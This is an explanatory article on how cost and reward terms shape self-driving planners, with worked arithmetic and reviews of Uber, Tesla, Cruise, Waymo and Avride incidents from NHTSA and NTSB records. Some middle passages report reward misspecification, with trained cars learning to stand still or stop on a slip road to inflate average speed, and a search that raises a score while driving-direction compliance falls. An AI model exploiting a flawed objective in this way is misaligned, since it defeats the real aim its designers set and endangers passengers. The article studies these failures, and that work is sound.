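The indifference check shows how a crash penalty can cause freezing. With a penalty of 500,000 for a crash and a reward of 10 for arriving, the car sets off only if it estimates the risk of a crash on the trip at less than about 1 in 50,000. If the planner estimates risk from 1,000 random samples, a single collision among them gives an estimate of 1 in 1,000 and adds 500 to the expected cost, fifty times the value of arriving. A penalty that is right in principle therefore requires risk estimates far more precise than many planners can produce.

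Poorly chosen reward terms can also teach a car not to drive. When Jaeger and colleagues trained cars with an older reward and large batches of experience, the cars learned to stay still on many routes because a stationary car still scored well for position and heading.

Designers often add a penalty for standing still. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), the car receives a moderate reward for a correct stop, such as at a red light, and an equal penalty for an unnecessary one. If the reward applied at every time step, the car could collect more of it by seeking out red lights, as some cars trained on an older reward function did.

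Increasing the weight on progress also penalises justified caution. Song and colleagues collected 503 pairs in which a human drove noticeably more slowly than an artificial alternative and the two were equal on every other term. The expert preferred the slower human in 304 pairs and the faster alternative in the other 199, so a progress term with one fixed weight would often be wrong. Setting a maximum acceptable risk works better, provided the risk estimates are accurate enough that ordinary driving stays within the limit.

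Some freezing occurs because the planner ignores what the car will learn later. In another of Jain and colleagues' simulations, a slow driver straddles the line between two lanes. The other driver might choose whichever lane the ego vehicle chooses, so the planner brakes. It would do better to wait a moment before committing to a lane, but the planner assumes that the car will carry out each plan to the end. The tuned cost function made the car delay its decision.

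### Drivers who react

Planners that complete their predictions before planning leave out the ego vehicle's influence on other drivers. Suppose a car is waiting to join a busy road, and its software predicts that every driver will keep a constant speed. Entering any gap then has a predicted collision probability of 0.3, which adds 300 to the cost at a weight of 1,000. Waiting adds 9, so the car waits until the traffic thins out.

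The engineers could get the car moving by cutting the weight on collisions below 30, but it would then also accept a 30 per cent chance of hitting someone who can't stop. The error is in the prediction, because in dense traffic the driver behind would probably slow down briefly. If that reduces the true collision probability to 0.001, merging has a cost of 1 and the original weights work.

The remedy is to predict other people's movements separately for each candidate plan. This is circular because the planner needs a prediction to choose a plan, and the prediction depends on the plan. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) avoids this by sampling plans with model predictive path integral control (MPPI). For each sampled plan, a learned traffic model simulates how the others would respond, and the planner then calculates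 the cost of the result. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) advances the simulation one step at a time, so the plan can also change in response to the others.

A car whose planner assumes that others will give way can drive too aggressively. If its cost function counts only collisions, forcing the driver behind to brake hard adds almost no cost as long as the model predicts that he will brake. The cost function then needs a term for the braking that the ego vehicle causes, like the one in Huang and colleagues' learned reward. The prediction also has to allow for a driver who is looking at his phone. If there were even a 1 per cent chance that he wouldn't react, and a collision were certain in that case, the cost of merging would rise by 10 and the car would wait.

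### Whether planners exploit errors less

Most of these tests concern trained policies, whose training can run for millions of steps and uncover any weakness in the reward. Engineers can reasonably reply that a planner has much less opportunity to exploit a flawed cost function, because it compares few candidate trajectories over a short horizon.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes an experiment that trained cars to join a simulated motorway. The training rewarded high average speed, although the real aum was a short average journey time. Small neural networks merged and slowed the traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. Stopping raised the average speed, because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but it left the merging car's passengers stuck. Allowing finer control of acceleration also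 reduced performance on the real aim while leaving the flawed reward about the same. By analogy, a planner with fifteen coarse candidates should find fewer loopholes in its cost function than one with thousands.

A small search protects only against loopholes that need an unusual or long manoeuvre, such as driving in circles. It does not prevent stopping on a slip road, because almost every planner has a candidate that stops and would choose it if the cost function favoured high average speed over the next few seconds.

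A short horizon also does not correct a collision penalty that is too low. With the weights from the double-parked van example, eight seconds of driving at 50 km/h gains progress worth 22, while the collision penalty is 1,000. Leaving the other terms aside, driving on therefore has a lower expected cost than standing still unless the collision probability exceeds 2.2 per cent. At that threshold, the vehicle would crash about once every 5 km. A shorter horizon gives the same rate because the value of the progress shrinks with it. The planner would still avoid a certain collision, but it would accept far too much risk in every cycle.

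TOAD, a method by Zhu and colleagues, searches for a better trajectory while the car drives, without changing the trained driving model. It samples candidates, keeps those with the highest predicted NAVSIM score and samples again around them. As the search continued, the official score of the candidate with the highest predicted score rose, but its compliance with driving direction, which the official score ignores, fell. TOAD limited this decline by choosing the final trajectory with a rule that also penalises discomfort and straying from the original plan. Average direction compliance fell only from 0.969 to 0.965.

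The reply is partly right, since the loss was small, but the protection weakens as the search improves. An engineer who installs a faster processor and triples the number of candidates could make the car drive worse without changing any weights. When TOAD searched on the second NAVSIM score, which does include driving direction, average compliance rose slightly.

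## What incidents on public roads show

Any of these design errors could cause a crash on a public road, but outsiders can rarely prove that one did, because developers seldom publish their cost functions and different faults can produce the same behaviour. When a car drives past a stopped school bus, its software may have failed to detect the flashing lights (a perception error) or wrongly predicted that the bus would pull away (a prediction error). The software may also have no rule for school buses, or may give the rule too little weight. The map may wrongly show a divided road, where oncoming drivers often don't have to stop, or a remote assistant may have told the car to go.

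Documents from US agencies are the best public evidence about these incidents. A company that recalls its software must describe the defect and the remedy to NHTSA, and the remedy sometimes shows what was wrong with the old version. But companies write these reports themselves and keep them short. When NHTSA opens an investigation, its first document lists concerns rather than findings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected cases in more depth to determine a probable cause, which can take more than a year.

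### Uber, Tesla and Cruise, 2018 to 2023

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, for example from vehicle to bicycle. This perception error led to a prediction error. Each change discarded her earlier positions, so the software did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

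When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back hard braking for one second, a delay that Uber had deliberately added to avoid braking for false alarms. Even after the delay, the software would not brake hard if that could no longer prevent the collision. One second of braking at 7 m/s² reduces a car's speed by 25 km/h, so this rule prevented a large reduction in harm. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

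In January 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars whose Full Self-Driving Beta software could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The software did this only on slow roads and only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The car could break the law even when perception and prediction worked correctly, because Tesla had designed it to. To fix this, Tesla disabled the function.

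A perception error led a Cruise robotaxi to drag a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit her and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and lost track of her, so the robotaxi pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor side collision, and a larger weight on harm in the cost function would not have protected her because the software was no longer tracking her. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay where they were after certain collisions.

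### Waymo and stopped school buses

After media reports, NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA published Waymo's unusually informative explanation as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's cars have features that stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. When a car had stopped for a school bus, its software could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The features already existed, but this behaviour appeared only after a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The corrected software no longer gives keeping out of the way priority over staying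 stopped for the bus.

The recall report identifies two causes, a change in prediction and a wrong priority, but it does not specify whether the priority was a weight, a written rule or something the system had learned.

Such an error can stay hidden. Suppose passing a stopped school bus has a cost of 20, and blocking a priority vehicle has a cost of 50 times the probability that the car is blocking one. If the software estimates that probability at 0.2, waiting has a cost of 10 and the car waits. If a new prediction method raises the estimate to 0.6, waiting has a cost of 30 and the car drives past the bus. The weights were wrong from the start, but the old method's estimate kept the error from showing in this scene. Returning to the old method would only hide the error again, whereas ranking the school-bus rule above the rule against blocking priority vehicles would correct it whatever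 the estimate.

Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and of no collisions. It finished updating its cars on 17 November, but the violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted 23 violations by late January 2026. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. Any of these that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

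The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an unoccupied Waymo that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This was an operations error, and changing the planner's priorities would not have prevented it if the planner treated the answer as fact. Engineers could require the car to remain stopped whenever its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, but a false detection could then leave it stranded.

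On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after the remedy date. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report, puts the number of vehicles covered at 2,895 and quotes Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March 2026.

The continuing violations show that the recall did not solve the whole problem. Most incidents came after the remedy, but this doesn't prove that it failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and NHTSA then had almost a year to collect reports. A fair test would compare violations per encounter with a school bus before and after the update, separated by cause.

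Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that he was confident the company's cars were better than human drivers around school buses. He said human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 violations a year before the district reduced the number (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). At that rate, humans would commit about 5,000 in half a school year, compared with Waymo's 23. Waymo's cars would have a lower violation rate than human drivers only if they made up more than about 1 in 200 of the vehicles that meet a stopped school bus. The reduction in human violations raises that threshold. The raw counts do not support Peña's claim without data on how often Waymo's cars and human drivers meet stopped school buses.

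### Construction zones and floodwater

Misplaced priorities may also have contributed to a second Waymo recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed. Waymo attributes this to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to failing to recognise the zone, or to both. On two days in April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs that they had not recognised. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

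The Phoenix events suggest a perception problem, perhaps together with missing map information. For the Bay Area events, it is unclear from Waymo's "and/or" how many cars recognised the construction zone and entered it anyway. The remedy covers 3,871 vehicles and changes both how they recognise construction zones and what they prioritise. It also slows a car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, so the car can be more careful before it is certain.

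On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross but continued at reduced speed. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

The report gives no reason for this response. The system may have treated the water as a soft constraint. Stopping on a fast road could cause a collision from behind, so a planner might weigh that risk against the chance that the water is deep. If stopping had a cost of 30 and losing control in deep water a cost of 1,000, the planner would drive on whenever it estimated the chance of deep water at less than 3 per cent. The software may instead have underestimated the depth, in which case the weights could have been reasonable.

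As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding. These restrictions work only if the company predicts where the water will be. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May. Later that month, it suspended service in six cities after two cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

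### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the scene from video. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign, then crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h). The girl reported minor injuries.

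Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's model of a fully attentive human driver gives an impact speed of about 14 mph. If the model is right, a car driven by that human would have hit her with more than five times the kinetic energy.

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objects to the comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he points out that the model measures only how a driver reacts once a hazard is visible. A careful driver outside a school at drop-off time might already have slowed down. Six days earlier, a Zoox robotaxi had hit an opening car door, and Koopman also asks whether a careful driver would have slowed or moved left before that crash.

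Waymo's figures support his objection. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. Braking from 17 to 6 mph therefore takes the same distance as stopping from 15.9 mph, since 17² − 6² = 253 and √253 ≈ 15.9. With the same braking, a car doing 15 mph when the girl appeared at the same distance would have stopped before reaching her. The speeds are approximate, so this calculation can't prove that 15 mph would have been slow enough, but it suggests that a small reduction in speed could have prevented the collision.

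The crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but it had just turned at a stop sign and may still have been accelerating. If it braked over about the last 3 metres, a gentle acceleration of 0.7 m/s² would have taken it from 15 mph at the end of the slower zone to 17 mph before braking.

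A legal speed can still be unsuitable for the conditions. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA announced that it would examine both the car's compliance with speed limits and whether it "exercised appropriate caution", given the children and the time of day. The evidence so far doesn't show how Waymo's software accounts for people hidden from the car's sensors. The car may not have slowed for hidden children at all, or it may have slowed too little because the software assigned a low probability to one appearing. A planner that places a hypothetical pedestrian behind parked cars could use a much higher probability near a school at 8:30 in the morning than on an ordinary street at midnight.

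The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists both this case and the Austin school-bus case as ongoing.

### Avride and "inappropriate assertiveness"

Avride operates robotaxis in Dallas through Uber, with a safety operator in the driver's seat. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 Avride crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. The opening document, *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), describes videos of the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The agency wrote that this "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

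Assertive driving suggests a weighting error, such as too large a reward for progress or too small a penalty for making others brake. But a car that overestimates a gap can look just as assertive as one that accepts a gap it has correctly estimated to be small. Hitting a stationary object suggests a problem with perception or vehicle control more than too large a reward for progress. According to Carrier Management (2026), Avride replied that most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users had set off many of the events.

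In August Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the cars could move sideways without giving way to a vehicle in the next lane or keeping a safe distance from it. Avride attributes this to "scenario-dependent constraints" that could let the system carry out inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence". The wording suggests both overconfident estimates and inadequate limits, but doesn't show which part of the software produced them.

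Avride's remedy was to restrict which lanes the car could move into and to block lane changes when the software detected a potential conflict. This added something close to a hard constraint, whether or not Avride also changed any weights. Avride released these updates between January and March, before NHTSA opened the investigation, and finished deploying them in late April. The recall concerns only sideways manoeuvres, so it does not explain why cars failed to slow for vehicles already ahead of them.

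The safety operators did not prevent these crashes. Avride acknowledges that a sudden sideways movement could leave the operator too little time to intervene, and has since added a collision warning. If a human is expected to correct a planner's rare bad choices, the car must carry out those choices slowly enough for the human to notice.

### Tesla's traffic violations

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* lists running red lights and driving in the wrong lane among the possible violations.

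Investigators cannot tell from a violation alone what caused it. After a video appeared to show a Waymo running a red light in Dallas, the company told a local broadcaster that the light was "heavily dimmed", according to the Dallas Observer. If so, the car may have misread the light, in which case a heavier penalty for crossing on red would not have helped. A Tesla that runs a red light might also have misread it, or its network might have learned to run red lights from human drivers. Such a network may have no separate red-light term for investigators to inspect.

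A petition submitted on 23 September 2026 alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA opened a case on 9 October to decide whether to open a defect investigation. UA.News, relaying a report by the news site Electrek, describes the evidence as three social media videos and four incidents, with no reported crashes or injuries. NHTSA estimates that the petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and is due to make its decision around 21 January 2027.

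If the speeding occurred, the cars may have lacked map data for the school zones, failed to detect the signs or followed a speed setting that allowed them to exceed the limit. Only the speed setting would resemble the rolling stops of 2022, a violation that Tesla's designers chose to allow.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

These cases don't show whether autonomous vehicles crash more often than human drivers. The most useful comparisons concern Waymo, and the company's own researchers produced much of the evidence. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the results as 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes per mile and 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury. In 2025 Kusano's team extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest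 reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's liability insurance claims with those of human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of the newest cars, many of which have automatic safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

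Waymo has an interest in these results, but bias alone could account for the whole 88 per cent reduction only if the estimated human claim rate were more than eight times the true rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* offers a partial check using crash reports from every company that files them with the federal government. It compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it needs no mileage figures. Its results are consistent with fewer intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but they can't show how large the reductions are.

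Liability claims mostly cover crashes for which Waymo might have to pay, so they may miss harm when a Waymo brakes suddenly and causes another driver to hit it from behind. Fatal crashes are still too rare for a precise comparison with human drivers. At the recent US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about two deaths over the 170.7 million driverless miles Waymo reported through 2025.

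The crash rates also reflect the whole service, including its maps, its remote assistants and its decisions to suspend driving in bad weather. If Waymo keeps its cars away from flooded roads, its crash rate can improve even though the planner would still drive into the water. The results provide little evidence about Avride or Tesla, whose software and operations are different.

A low average crash rate can also hide a serious error in a rare situation. Suppose a car has 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in ordinary traffic, but ten times as many in situations that account for one in a thousand human injury crashes. It would still have 79 per cent fewer injury crashes overall. The school-bus violations described in Waymo's recall report don't affect the company's crash rate, because none of them ended in a collision.
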